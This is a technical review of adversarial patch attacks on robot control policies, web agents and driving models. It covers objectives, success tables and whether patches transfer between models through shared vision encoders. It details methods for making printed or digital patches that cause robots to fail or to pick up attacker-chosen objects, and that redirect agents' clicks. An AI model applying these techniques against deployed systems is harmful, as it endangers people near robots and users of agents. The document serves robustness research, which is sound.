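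Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also tested a printed patch on a ROKAE arm controlled by OpenVLA, with one camera overhead. The patch was 18 centimetres square and stood on a rigid support facing the camera, which avoided most problems with viewing angle and curling. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. Success fell from 72% to 12% when the robot had to put a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% when it had to move a toy tiger between bowls. The outcome was untargeted, meaning that the patch made the robot fail without steering it toward a specific action chosen by the attacker.

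Drops of 60 and 50 percentage points are far too large to be chance. But the team reports no control test with a blank or random patch, either on the real robot or in simulation. This omission is especially important because the method places the patch where the model attends to the objects named in the instruction. Even a plain square there might hide those objects and shift the model's attention. In simulation, placing the patch by attention worked better than placing it randomly, but that result fits both an effect of the patch's adversarial pattern and an effect that any square in that position would have.

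### Making a real arm pick up the wrong object

Targeted trials are less exposed to this problem, because a blank sheet may make a robot drop a carrot but is unlikely to make it pick up a knife instead. However, TRAP takes its target actions from recorded runs. Once the patch affects a real run, the robot's hand reaches positions that aren't in the recordings, and the recorded action may no longer be the right one.

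Ye and colleagues address this with TRACO, which runs the robot policy with the current patch in place. At each new position, it computes the action the same policy would take if given the attacker's instruction, and uses that action as the new target. Further updates focus on the point where the hand first strays from a successful run, while preserving the steps before it. In simulation, this raised the patches' average success rate across five policies only from 46.2% to 50.6% on new layouts, and one policy became harder to redirect.

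In the physical trials, all the patches were printed, and an attack succeeded if the robot completed the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues used an arm controlled by GraspVLA, and Ye and colleagues used a small SO-101 arm controlled by the GR00T policy.

| Attack | Position of the patch | Requested object → attacker's object | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | Flat on the table, uncovered | Carrot → knife | 5 of 15 |
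| TRAP, direct pixel optimisation | Tablecloth with objects on it | Carrot → knife | 19 of 50 |
| TRAP, smoother camouflage | Tablecloth with objects on it | Carrot → knife | 17 of 50 |
| Older attack on actions | Wall | Toy bee → watch | 4 of 15 |
| TRACO | Wall | Toy bee → watch | 8 of 15 |

With the uncovered patch, TRAP corrupted the model's reasoning at least once in 13 of the 15 trials, so corrupting it briefly is much easier than controlling a whole movement. The tablecloth results are surprising because covering the central tenth of a patch had stopped TRAP completely on GraspVLA in simulation. Objects on a tablecloth may leave more of the important areas visible, or its preparation may have made the attack work despite them. The attack still worked after Huang and colleagues added, removed or moved objects on the cloth.

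Ye and colleagues also ran the SO-101 arm without a patch. It picked up the bee in all 15 trials when asked for the bee, and the watch in 14 of 15 when asked for the watch. The eight wrong pickups under TRACO are therefore convincing evidence that a printed patch can redirect a real arm. The evidence that TRACO is better than the older attack is weaker, because the two attacks differed by four trials in 15, which is only about one and a half standard errors.

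## Patches that transfer between robot policies

An attacker may not know which policy controls a robot, or may be unable to get its weights. A patch made on a public policy helps such an attacker only if it transfers to the robot's policy. In published tests, patches made on OpenVLA transfer well to policies fine-tuned from it, but much less well to policies of a different design.

### Why patches tuned to actions overfit

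UADA and the related objectives that Wang, Han and colleagues designed measure an error in the robot's movement and trace it back through the action head, language model and encoder to the pixels, so the finished patch depends on details of all three components. An objective that moves OpenVLA's output from one bin to another has no direct counterpart in a policy with a different output format. The benchmark *AttackVLA* (2025) tested UADA and UPA only on policies that divide movements into bins, because π0-FAST encodes actions differently. Even among policies with bins, UADA's success rate varied from 100% of runs on OpenVLA to 39.5% on SpatialVLA.

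*VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested other policies with a UADA patch prepared on the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO's spatial suite. The OpenVLA versions for the other three suites failed in 92% to 100% of runs with this patch. UniVLA, which learns its representation of actions partly from video, failed in only 10% to 25%. CronusVLA, which uses several frames and outputs continuous actions, failed in 6% to 18%, barely more often than with a patch of random noise.

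An alternative is to attack an earlier stage. Policies differ most in how they output actions, but nearly all of them turn an image into tile vectors and pass these to a language model. A patch that corrupts these vectors may therefore work on more policies.

### EDPA: disturbing the encoder's output

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack the vectors with two objectives. Their method is called EDPA, for Embedding Disruption Patch Attack. Write p_i for the clean vector of tile i after the projector, p′_i for the same tile's vector with the patch present, and w_j for the vector of the instruction's j-th token. With N tiles and M tokens, the attacker maximises

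$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

This quantity grows when the patch changes how closely the tiles match the instruction, in either direction. The other objective makes each clean tile hard to match with its patched version. It is the same contrastive loss, apart from the sign, that Pang and colleagues use on a VLM's tile vectors. (The formulas for the two objectives appear under each other's headings in the paper.)

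The contrastive objective may matter more. Unlike CLIP's training, a VLA's training doesn't directly reward high cosine similarity between matching images and words. When Xu and colleagues varied the weights of the two objectives, the attack worked on OpenVLA with every mixture, while π0 failed more often as the contrastive objective's weight rose.

Xu and colleagues call EDPA model-agnostic because the attacker needs no knowledge of the robot or its action format, but the attacker does need the encoder's weights. In the main tests, they prepared each patch on the victim's own encoder, so those results don't measure transfer between models. An appendix reports transfer tests, in which they prepared the patches on the base model from which each victim was fine-tuned. The table gives average failure rates over LIBERO's four suites.

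| Condition | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.3% | 2.8% | 14.7% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 14.3% | 19.4% |
| EDPA, prepared on the base model | 75.1% | 29.8% | 23.9% |
| EDPA, prepared on the victim's encoder | 100% | 64.8% | 46.1% |

Xu and colleagues compare the base-model patches with clean frames and report increases of about 50, 27 and 9 percentage points. Compared with random noise, the increases are 28, 15 and 4.5 points, so very little of the effect on π0 survives. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, and the tests gave each camera its own patch, which a single printed sheet couldn't do. Changing the tasks mattered less than changing the weights. Patches prepared on frames from the spatial suite still made OpenVLA fail in every run on the other suites. (The same study uses EDPA patches to retrain the encoder as a defence.)

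### UPA-RFAS: features, attention and meaning

Lu and colleagues presented their attack, UPA-RFAS, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026. The attacker uses gradients from one surrogate policy to optimize a three-part objective, producing a single patch for use against a range of unseen policies.

The first part shifts the visual features, which are the projector's output. One term increases the total absolute difference between the clean and patched features. A contrastive term makes an image's patched features hard to match with its clean features, using other images for comparison. Lu and colleagues say the first term mainly controls the size of the shift and the second its direction.

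While optimising the patch, the attack also adds faint noise to each image to counteract the displacement the patch causes, so the patch has to work in spite of it. Earlier research on image classifiers found that attacks transfer better when they are developed on surrogate models trained to resist attacks. Retraining a VLA this way would take a great deal of computation, so the noise serves as a substitute that needs much less.

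The second part captures attention. For the instruction words that attend most strongly to the image, let d_in be the change in the share of attention on the patch's tiles, d_out the change on all other tiles, and d_max the largest increase on any single tile outside the patch. The attacker maximises

$$d_{\text{in}}-\lambda\max(0,d_{\text{out}})-\max\big(0,\;m-(d_{\text{in}}-d_{\text{max}})\big)$$

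The last term requires the patch to gain more attention than any other tile by a margin m. The middle term has almost no effect because attention shares add up to 1. Any attention the patch gains is lost by the other tiles, so d_out is negative whenever the patch gains attention.

The third part creates a mismatch in meaning. Let v be the average feature vector under the patch, a_k the vectors of short command words such as "open" or "left", and c the vector of the user's instruction. The attacker maximises

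$$\alpha\log\sum_k e^{\,v\cdot a_k/\tau}-\beta\,v\cdot c$$

This moves the patch's features towards at least one of the command words and away from the instruction. The attack is still untargeted because it doesn't choose which wrong action the robot takes.

### What the linear-alignment bound guarantees

Lu and colleagues support the feature objective with a mathematical argument. Let f_s(x) be the surrogate's visual features for a clean image x, f_v(x) the victim's, and x̃ the patched image. They assume that a single matrix A converts one model's features into the other's, apart from a remainder e:

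$$f_v(x)=f_s(x)A+e(x),\qquad \|e(\tilde x)-e(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon_E$$

In words, the victim's features are a linear transformation of the surrogate's, and adding the patch changes the unexplained remainder by at most ε_E. Write Δz for the patch's effect on the surrogate's features and Δg for its effect on the victim's. Subtracting the clean equation from the patched one gives Δg = ΔzA + Δe. Multiplying by A leaves Δz with at least σ_min times its length, where σ_min is the matrix's smallest singular value, and the remainder can cancel at most ε_E of that. Therefore

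$$\|\Delta g\|_2\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|_2-\varepsilon_E$$

The proof is correct, but Lu and colleagues don't report the two constants that determine whether the bound guarantees anything. They support the assumption with a linear regression from surrogate to victim features (R² of about 0.654) and near-perfect correlations along the best-matched directions. They don't say which victim these figures describe.

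An R² of 0.654 means that the linear map accounts for 65.4% of the variance in the victim's features, so the typical error is √0.346, or about 0.59 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the two models represent images in related ways, but little evidence about ε_E, because R² is an average over images and ε_E has to hold for every clean image and its patched version. If the remainders of the two images were unrelated, they would typically differ by √2 × 0.59, or about 0.83 standard deviations. They should usually differ by less, since the images share most of the scene. But a map fitted to ordinary images would be least reliable on a patch optimised to produce unusual features, and Lu and colleagues report no separate test of the map on patched images.

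The other constant, σ_min, depends on the worst-matched direction, while the near-perfect correlations are for the best-matched ones. If A preserves 90% of a change along one direction and 1% along another, σ_min is 0.01. When the surrogate's features move by 10 standard deviations, the bound guarantees a movement of only 0.1 minus ε_E in the victim's features. If ε_E is 0.83, this is negative, so the bound guarantees no movement. Lu and colleagues describe the shared structure as low-dimensional, which suggests that many directions have almost no counterpart in the victim.

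The bound gives no guarantee for π0, because OpenVLA's language model takes vectors of 4,096 numbers and π0's takes vectors of 2,048, and any linear map from longer vectors to shorter ones sends some directions to zero. A patch can still transfer if it moves the features mainly along shared directions. The R² makes this plausible, but confirming it requires experiments.

A large shift in the victim's features does not imply a wrong action either, because the bound concerns only the length of the shift, not its direction. A small shift Δg changes the action by roughly JΔg, where J describes how the rest of the policy responds to its visual features. (Liu, Lin and colleagues use the same kind of approximation for the vectors just before the action output.) If J maps Δg to zero, the action stays roughly the same. Even if the action changes, the error may be smaller than one of OpenVLA's action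 bins, or the policy may correct it at the next frame.

### Transfer to OpenVLA's relatives and to π0

Lu and colleagues tested transfer on π0 and on OpenVLA-OFT, which keeps OpenVLA's backbone but outputs continuous actions. "OpenVLA-oft-w" is a single OFT model trained on all four LIBERO suites, while the ordinary OFT victims are four models, each trained on one suite. The table gives average task success over 400 runs per condition. "Best older patch" is the patch made with whichever of Wang, Han and colleagues' objectives lowered success the most.

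| Victim | No patch | Simulated: best older patch | Simulated: UPA-RFAS | "Physical": best older patch | "Physical": UPA-RFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 65.0% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 60.75% | 43.5% | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 88.5% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |

The label "physical" is misleading because, as in Wang, Han and colleagues' study, it refers to the surrogate and its training data rather than to a printed patch. The victims ran in the LIBERO simulator in both settings. Lu and colleagues prepared the patch for the simulated setting on an OpenVLA-7B model fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. For the "physical" setting, they used the general OpenVLA-7B and BridgeData V2's recordings of real robots. The second setting is a harder test of transfer because the attacker prepares the patch without any images from the simulator, but it doesn't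 test the effects of printing, lighting or camera angle. An appendix attributes the weaker results partly to the smoother trajectories and mechanical redundancy of real robots, which cannot affect a simulated run.

The same appendix briefly describes a trial on a real robot, with three tasks apparently repeated three times each. Every run with the patch failed, but nine failures in nine runs would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28%. The description also omits the policy's name, the number of successes without a patch, and any comparison with a harmless print.

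The fall from 98.25% to 5.75% is the strongest result, and it is far too large to come from the patch's mere presence. But the victim is closely related to the surrogate. Three of the six older patches also lowered its success by more than half, so a patch tuned to OpenVLA's bins can still work on a related model with continuous actions. Shared training data matters too. UPA-RFAS and a UADA patch each reduced success to 3% on the OFT model for LIBERO-Long, whose training data the surrogate had also seen. On the other three OFT models, success rates under UPA-RFAS were 43% to 66%.

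Lu and colleagues then removed parts of the attack one at a time, testing each version on the four ordinary OFT models in the "physical" setting. A higher success rate for the models means a weaker attack.

| Version of the attack | Victim's task success |
|---|---|
| Full UPA-RFAS | 61.5% |
| Without the counteracting noise | 62.25% |
| Without attention capture | 62.5% |
| Without semantic mismatch | 63.5% |
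| Without the absolute-difference term | 64.0% |
| Without the contrastive term | 70.75% |
| Without the whole feature objective | 85.75% |

With 400 runs per version, the difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The feature objective clearly matters, since without it the attack is no better than the best older patch. The contrastive term probably accounts for much of the objective's effect. The gains from attention capture, semantic mismatch and noise are all small enough to be due to chance. The choice of command words had a larger effect than the semantic term. The victim succeeded in 71.25% of runs with verbs alone and 75.0% with directions alone, so a poor choice of words was worse for the attacker than leaving the term out.

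Transfer to π0 is weak. UPA-RFAS lowered π0's success by 6 points in the simulated setting and 8.5 in the "physical" one. The transfer tests did not include a random patch for comparison, but in Xu and colleagues' tests random noise alone lowered π0's success by almost 5 points. Much of the drop under UPA-RFAS could therefore come from having any patch in view.

Others have since adapted UPA-RFAS to policies that also predict how a scene will change, again with modest results. Liu, Lin and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of one such policy, LaWAM, to 81.0%, compared with 92.25% under a random patch. In *PASA-KV* (2026), FastWAM's success rate stayed between 71.4% and 90.8% under UPA-RFAS and three action-based attacks. The *PASA-KV* version of UPA-RFAS lacked the semantic term, though Lu and colleagues' own ablation suggests that this made little difference.

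### VLA-Hijack: imitating the robot's arm

Patches often come to resemble a robot arm even when they are not optimized to. Xu and colleagues observed this with EDPA and suggest that encoders overfit to the arm because it appears in nearly every training image. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that a UADA patch adds strong robot-like features where it lies, an effect it calls a "phantom robot". Lu and colleagues see the resemblance as a sign of overfitting and say that their own patch avoids it. Fu and colleagues instead argue that every policy has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a false arm should mislead policies of many designs.

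Their attack, VLA-Hijack, has two parts. One suppresses the features of the real arm. If z_i and z′_i are the clean and patched vectors of tile i, and the weight W_i is larger where the encoder's attention is stronger, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i W_i\cos(z'_i,z_i)}{\sum_i W_i}$$

The other part gives the patch the features of a robot arm. It moves the patch's tile vectors alternately towards the vectors of words such as "robot" and "claw" and towards the average vector of the real arm in clean images.

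Fu and colleagues made a patch using the general OpenVLA-7B model and BridgeData V2. They then tested it in LIBERO on three policies, each with a separate model for each of four suites, for 12 models in total. The table gives each policy's average failure rate, with 500 runs per suite.

| Condition | OpenVLA | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 25.6% | 5.1% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 31.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
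| Picture of a robot arm | 50.1% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| UADA, three position values | 35.9% | 9.4% | 10.9% |
| VLA-Hijack | 99.8% | 73.5% | 17.8% |

The transfer to UniVLA is impressive because the attacker used neither its weights nor images from the simulator. However, OpenVLA and UniVLA both descend from the public VLM Prismatic-7B, according to Pang and colleagues, who prepare patches on that VLM without using any robot policy. CronusVLA's failure rate rose by only about 8 points over random noise. UniVLA's average also covers a wide range, from 100% on the object suite to 17.8% on the goal suite. Such a large difference between two versions of the same policy suggests that locating the arm isn't equally important to every policy.

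Fu and colleagues' comparison with older attacks is less reliable. Their UADA patch on a single position value made the model it was prepared on fail in 38.8% of runs, whereas Wang, Han and colleagues reported 100% for that objective on another version of OpenVLA. For UADA patches prepared with BridgeData V2 on all three position values, Lu and colleagues reported a 100% failure rate for OpenVLA in LIBERO, but Fu and colleagues measured 35.9%. Differences in patch position or optimisation length might explain these gaps. VLA-Hijack's reported lead of more than 40 points over older attacks may therefore be too large. The tests also omit EDPA and UPA-RFAS, so they don't show which feature attack transfers best.

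VLA-Hijack may also not work for the reason Fu and colleagues give. A plain picture of an arm harms OpenVLA considerably but the other two policies very little, so resembling an arm isn't enough. When Fu and colleagues removed the suppression part, the attack lost nearly all its effect on UniVLA. They take this as evidence that the real arm must disappear from the features before a false one can replace it. But the suppression part changes features across the whole image, giving extra weight to areas of strong attention, which include the target object as well as the arm. It may simply be another way of displacing visual features, as the most important component of UPA-RFAS does. Restricting suppression to the arm's tiles, or weighting all tiles equally, would help separate the two explanations, but Fu and colleagues report neither test.

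## Shared vision backbones as a common point of failure

Adversarial patches made using OpenVLA work best on closely related models. If the reason is a shared vision encoder, anyone who downloads that encoder can prepare attacks on many systems. The evidence supports this for some attacks meant only to make a robot fail. Attacks meant to produce a particular click or answer have needed models that share much more than an encoder.

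### Which systems share an encoder

Experiments on web agents and robots repeatedly use a few public encoders. Builders of VLMs often leave these encoders unchanged. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) describes a common recipe that first trains the projector between the encoder and the language model, then trains the projector and the language model together. LLaVA-1.5 and the Prismatic VLMs, on which OpenVLA is based, follow similar recipes. Robot developers are more likely to train the encoder as well.

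| Model | Used as | Vision encoder | Encoder's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | VLM in web agents | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Frozen |
| Prismatic-7B | Ancestor of OpenVLA and UniVLA | SigLIP and DINOv2 | Frozen |
| OpenVLA | Robot policy | SigLIP and DINOv2, from Prismatic-7B | Fine-tuned on robot data |
| π0.5 | Robot policy | SigLIP-based, from PaliGemma-3B | Large share of PaliGemma's weights updated |

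An encoder's name therefore identifies only the weights it started from, which may have changed since. Outsiders cannot draw up such a table for agents that run on closed commercial models.

### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure occurs when a single cause makes several components fail together. Two pumps on one power supply are a standard example, because the second pump is no use as a backup when the power goes out. Reliability engineers often estimate the risk with the beta-factor model, which attributes a share β of each component's failure probability p to a common cause and treats the rest as independent. For three components, the probability that all of them fail is roughly

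$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^3$$

Suppose three robot policies each fail with probability 0.3. If their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If their failures always coincide, that probability is 0.3. If half of each policy's failure probability comes from a common cause, the probability that all three fail is 0.15 + 0.15³, or about 0.153, more than five times the independent figure. If only a tenth comes from a common cause, the probability is about 0.05, still nearly double the independent figure. A common cause removes much of the protection from having three policies, even though the average number that fail is 0.9 in every case.

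Using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independent failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running on 23 models, write 48 versions of the same program. The versions still showed substantial common-mode failure.

β is harder to estimate when there is an attacker, because the attacker deliberately looks for a common cause of failure. Policies that fail independently under ordinary conditions might all fail when shown the same patch. Transfer studies only partly help, since they usually report how often each policy fails but not whether the policies fail in the same situations. If two policies each fail in 60% of situations under one patch, they could fail together in anywhere from 20% to 60% of them.

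Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that captures this overlap. They take a pool of M models and ask how few altered versions of an input would fool a given share of them. If C(x′) is the set of models that the altered input x′ fools, the measure for a share 1 − δ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\,\min_V\Big\{|V| \;:\; \Big|\bigcup_{x'\in V}C(x')\Big|\ \ge\ (1-\delta)M\Big\}$$

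where V is a set of altered inputs. For a pool of 20 models and a share of 85%, the result is 0.05 if one input fools 17 models and 0.85 if each of the 17 needs its own. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried this on 20 small classifiers of handwritten digits. After they trained all 20 on labels from the same teacher model, fewer inputs were enough to fool 85% of the pool, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. A success rate measured on one model at a time would have missed the change.

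### Attacking a policy through its ancestor

In an October 2026 study, Pang and colleagues test whether a robot policy inherits weaknesses from the VLM it was built from. The attacker knows which public VLM the policy's developers started from and has some images and instructions like those the robot will receive, but cannot inspect or query that policy or any other robot policy. Pang and colleagues expected the attack to work because robot datasets are much smaller and narrower than the VLM's training data, so the policy should retain much of what the VLM learned.

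One of their objectives, described earlier, disturbs the tile vectors that come out of the projector. Another works deeper in the language model. At a middle layer, it compares the vector h_i of tile i with the vectors w_q that the language model uses to output words such as "bowl" or "red":

$$s_i=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\text{norm}(h_i)\cdot w_q$$

Q holds words for the object in the instruction, its attributes and its location. A high score means that the tile's vector points towards these words, and the patch is designed to lower the scores of the tiles that originally scored highest. The joint attack uses both objectives but starts with the tile-vector objective alone. On LIBERO's spatial suite, OpenVLA's success rate was 39.0% under this staged attack and 47.0% when both objectives were used from the start.

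The table gives average task success for patches prepared on Prismatic-7B with LIBERO images. The patches covered 5% of the image at random positions. Pang and colleagues made five patches per attack and ran each policy 500 times per LIBERO suite. For the last two older attacks, they adapted the objectives to the VLM and dropped the parts that need a robot policy.

| Condition | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
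|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.75% | 93.1% |
| Plain grey patch | 48.2% | 74.4% |
| Random noise | 49.0% | 67.6% |
| EDPA, adapted | 46.2% | 59.1% |
| UPA-RFAS, adapted | 41.5% | 55.9% |
| Tile vectors only | 35.5% | 48.1% |
| Words only | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Joint attack | 33.2% | 46.0% |

The joint attack lowered OpenVLA's success by about 36 percentage points, but a meaningless patch lowered it by about 20, so the optimised pattern accounts for 15 or 16 points. On UniVLA, the optimised pattern lowered success by 22 points more than noise did and 28 more than a grey patch did. These effects are much smaller than the total drops, but they are far too large to be chance and are good evidence that the two policies inherited a weakness from Prismatic.

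The attacker doesn't need images from the victim's environment. Patches prepared with BridgeData V2's recordings of real robots did about as well in the simulator, with success rates of 32.9% for OpenVLA and 46.9% for UniVLA.

Pang and colleagues say that the attack is strongest on tasks that depend on locating an object precisely. On OpenVLA, the joint attack lowered success by 27 points more than noise did on the spatial suite, but by only 8 points more on the long tasks. But under noise, OpenVLA completed 66.2% of the spatial tasks and only 21.5% of the long ones, so success on the long tasks had much less room to fall. Relative to those rates, the drops are almost the same, at 41% and 39%, so the difference in points only weakly supports their claim.

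### When a policy doesn't inherit the weakness

To test whether using OpenVLA's own ancestor matters, Pang and colleagues also prepared patches on two other VLMs and tried them on OpenVLA. LLaVA-1.5 has the same Llama 2 language backbone as OpenVLA but a CLIP encoder. With its patches, OpenVLA's success rate was 43.8%, about 5 points lower than with noise. PaliGemma has a different language model, but its encoder is based on SigLIP, which also makes up half of OpenVLA's encoder. With its patches, the success rate was 48.7%, no different from the rate with noise.

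Pang and colleagues conclude that sharing a language model isn't enough for strong transfer. The PaliGemma result suggests that having a SigLIP encoder in both models isn't enough either. However, the paper doesn't report how badly the PaliGemma patches disturbed PaliGemma itself, so the patches may have been weak.

The ancestor attack failed on π0.5, even though Pang and colleagues prepared patches on its true ancestor, PaliGemma, and used a separate patch for each of its two cameras. With LIBERO images, π0.5's success rate was between 92.2% and 93.7% under the three attacks, compared with 94.6% under noise and 96.6% without a patch. They attribute the failure to how much PaliGemma's weights changed during training and to the smoothing effect of flow matching.

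They didn't test the two reasons separately, but Xu and colleagues' results on the related policy π0 favour the change in weights as the explanation. π0 also uses flow matching, but EDPA patches prepared on its own encoder did much more damage than patches prepared on its base model, so flow matching evidently didn't stop a patch that fitted the current encoder.

Shared ancestry cannot explain one result of the π0.5 test. UADA patches prepared on OpenVLA, which has a different ancestor, lowered π0.5's success rate to 87.7% with LIBERO images and 82.9% with BridgeData V2. Patches prepared on π0.5's own ancestor left its success rate higher than both figures in every case.

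### TAPDreamer: a patch made on the encoder alone

An ancestor VLM contains an encoder, a projector and a language model, so a successful ancestor attack doesn't show which of them made it work. *TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used only an encoder to attack FastWAM and other world action models, which also predict how a scene will change. The models tested use a public variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images so that a generative model can work with them. Unlike CLIP and SigLIP, it doesn't match images to text.

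The attacker takes six frames from recordings of one task and looks for a patch p that changes the encoder's output as much as possible:

$$\max_p\ \frac{1}{JN}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big\|E(T_p(x_j))-E(x_j)\big\|_1$$

J is the number of frames, N is the number of values in the output, and T_p pastes the patch into a fixed place. The patch covered about 6.5% of the input. Xuanyu Lu and colleagues made one patch for LIBERO and one for RoboTwin, a simulator with 50 two-armed tasks. The table shows task success on the full task sets.

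| Policy and simulator | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, LIBERO | 97.7% | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| DreamWAM-uncond, LIBERO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 1.5% |
| DreamWAM-joint, LIBERO | 97.7% | 86.1% | 1.0% |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 90.9% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 86.6% | 82.4% | 10.6% |

The random patches had the same size and position, so the optimised pattern must have caused most of the damage. The policies produce their actions in different ways, and none of them was used to make the patches. This is the clearest evidence that a shared encoder can be a common point of failure.

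Xuanyu Lu and colleagues also traced how a small patch can affect the whole scene. Less than 1% of the change (measured by squared magnitude) lay outside the patch's area before the encoder's self-attention layer, and about 71% did after it. Restoring the layer's attention weights to their clean values removed about two-thirds of the change in the encoder's output and in the robot's action. A random patch's effect stayed almost entirely within its own area.

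The change was also nearly the same in every scene, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 between tasks, which explains why six frames from one task were enough. In FastWAM, the change pushed the arm downwards, suppressed lifting and tended to open the gripper, even though the objective did not include actions.

An important weakness of the attack is that it depends on the patch's position. Moving the LIBERO patch to any of the other three corners returned FastWAM's success rate to between 93.5% and 95.0%, close to its rate with a random patch in the same corner. New patches optimised for those corners lowered it to zero again. An attacker therefore has to know where the patch will appear in the processed image, which is much easier for someone with access to the camera frames than for someone placing a sticker on a table.

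In a test on an SO-101 arm with 50 trials per condition, success fell from 92% to 0% for FastWAM and from 80% to 20% for DreamWAM. It is unclear what this means for printed patches, because the paper's ethics statement says that all experiments took place in simulation and altered the input images, which contradicts the robot test. The researchers show a run with a white patch of the same size but give no success rate for it.

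Policies with a different kind of encoder seem to have different weaknesses. With UADA and UPA-RFAS patches prepared on VLAs, FastWAM still had success rates of 75.9% and 76.6%, only about 5 points lower than with a random patch.

### WebMirage within and across model families

Web agents show a similar divide between related and unrelated models. Han and colleagues made adversarial images using one VLM and tested them, unchanged, on agents that ran on another. As in their main tests, an attack succeeded if the agent clicked the attacker's item.

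| Prepared on | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Same lineage* | | |
| CogVLM | CogAgent | 93.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.5 | 92.5% |
| MiniCPM-o | MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 89.3% |
| Phi-3 Vision | Phi-3.5 Vision | 88.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VILA | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | 81.2% |
| *Different lineage* | | |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Mini-Gemini | 18.6% |
| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.6 | 15% |
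| Phi-3 Vision | LLaVA-1.5 | 4.5% |

Han and colleagues attribute the high rates to features shared by models in the same lineage, and note that these models largely have the same vision encoders and image processing. But related models usually have similar language models and training data too, so the upper half of the table doesn't show which of these similarities causes the high rates.

The OpenFlamingo result is more informative. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA used the same CLIP encoder in tests by Huang, Erfani and colleagues. LLaVA-1.5 takes larger images than the LLaVA model they tested, so its encoder weights may not be identical to OpenFlamingo's, but the two encoders are at least closely related. The adversarial images still worked less than a third as often on OpenFlamingo as on VILA or ShareGPT4V.

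Even across lineages, the pictures made the attacker's command more likely in every pair, and its negative log-likelihood fell by 32% to 70%. On OpenFlamingo it fell from 1.305 to 0.392. If this is an average per token, as in WebMirage's loss, the typical probability of a token in the command rose from 27% to 68%. Usually that wasn't enough to change the click. A small model update or a different request might change it in some of the cases that came close, but Han and colleagues don't test this. They also give no transfer results for random noise, so the lowest rate, 4.5%, may have little to do with the attack.

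### Three driving models

In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) report that adversarial patches transfer best between models with CLIP encoders. They tested three VLMs for driving in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. They made a patch for each model by querying the model, without using its gradients, and then tried every patch on every model. The table shows the share of trials or frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

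| Patch made for | Dolphins (CLIP) | OmniDrive (EVA-02) | LeapVAD (Qwen-VL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Fernandez and colleagues group Dolphins and LeapVAD as CLIP-based models, but their overview lists LeapVAD's encoder as Qwen-VL. The success rates don't support the grouping either, because attacks transferred most successfully between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, in both directions. A second scenario, with a billboard beside a motorway, produced the same pattern.

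The highest transfer rate in Fernandez and colleagues' results is between two models with different encoders, but a calculation error hides this. They define the transfer rate as a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was made for. The LeapVAD patch has a success rate of 72.1% on OmniDrive and 71.7% on LeapVAD, so its transfer rate is 1.01. They print 0.85, which is the result of dividing 72.1 by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead.

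The matrix provides some evidence that patches can transfer well without a shared encoder, but each cell rests on five trials of about ten frames each. The researchers recorded how often the models recommended unsafe actions without a patch, but they didn't subtract that rate from the results in the matrix or test a random patch. Some of the apparent transfer may come from models that recommend unsafe actions even without a patch, or that any large, strange poster would confuse.

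### The encoder or the whole ancestor

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the closest thing to a controlled comparison, though they studied a different kind of attack. They optimised images to make VLMs comply with harmful requests and tested more than 40 open models. Many came from the Prismatic family, which combines the same few vision backbones and language models in different ways. The images always worked on the models they were optimised on but transferred little or not at all to others, even when both models had the same vision backbone.

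Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between nearly identical VLMs. In one test, four VLMs started from the same encoders, projectors and language models and differed only in some of their training data. An image prepared on one model raised the score for harmful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was prepared on. They found no transfer between models that had the same starting point but differed in whether the projector had a separate training stage.

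This fits WebMirage's results and explains why they need not conflict with TAPDreamer's. The change in the encoder's output that produces a chosen answer depends on the projector and language model behind it, so the same change may produce a different answer in another model. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can use almost any large change in that output.

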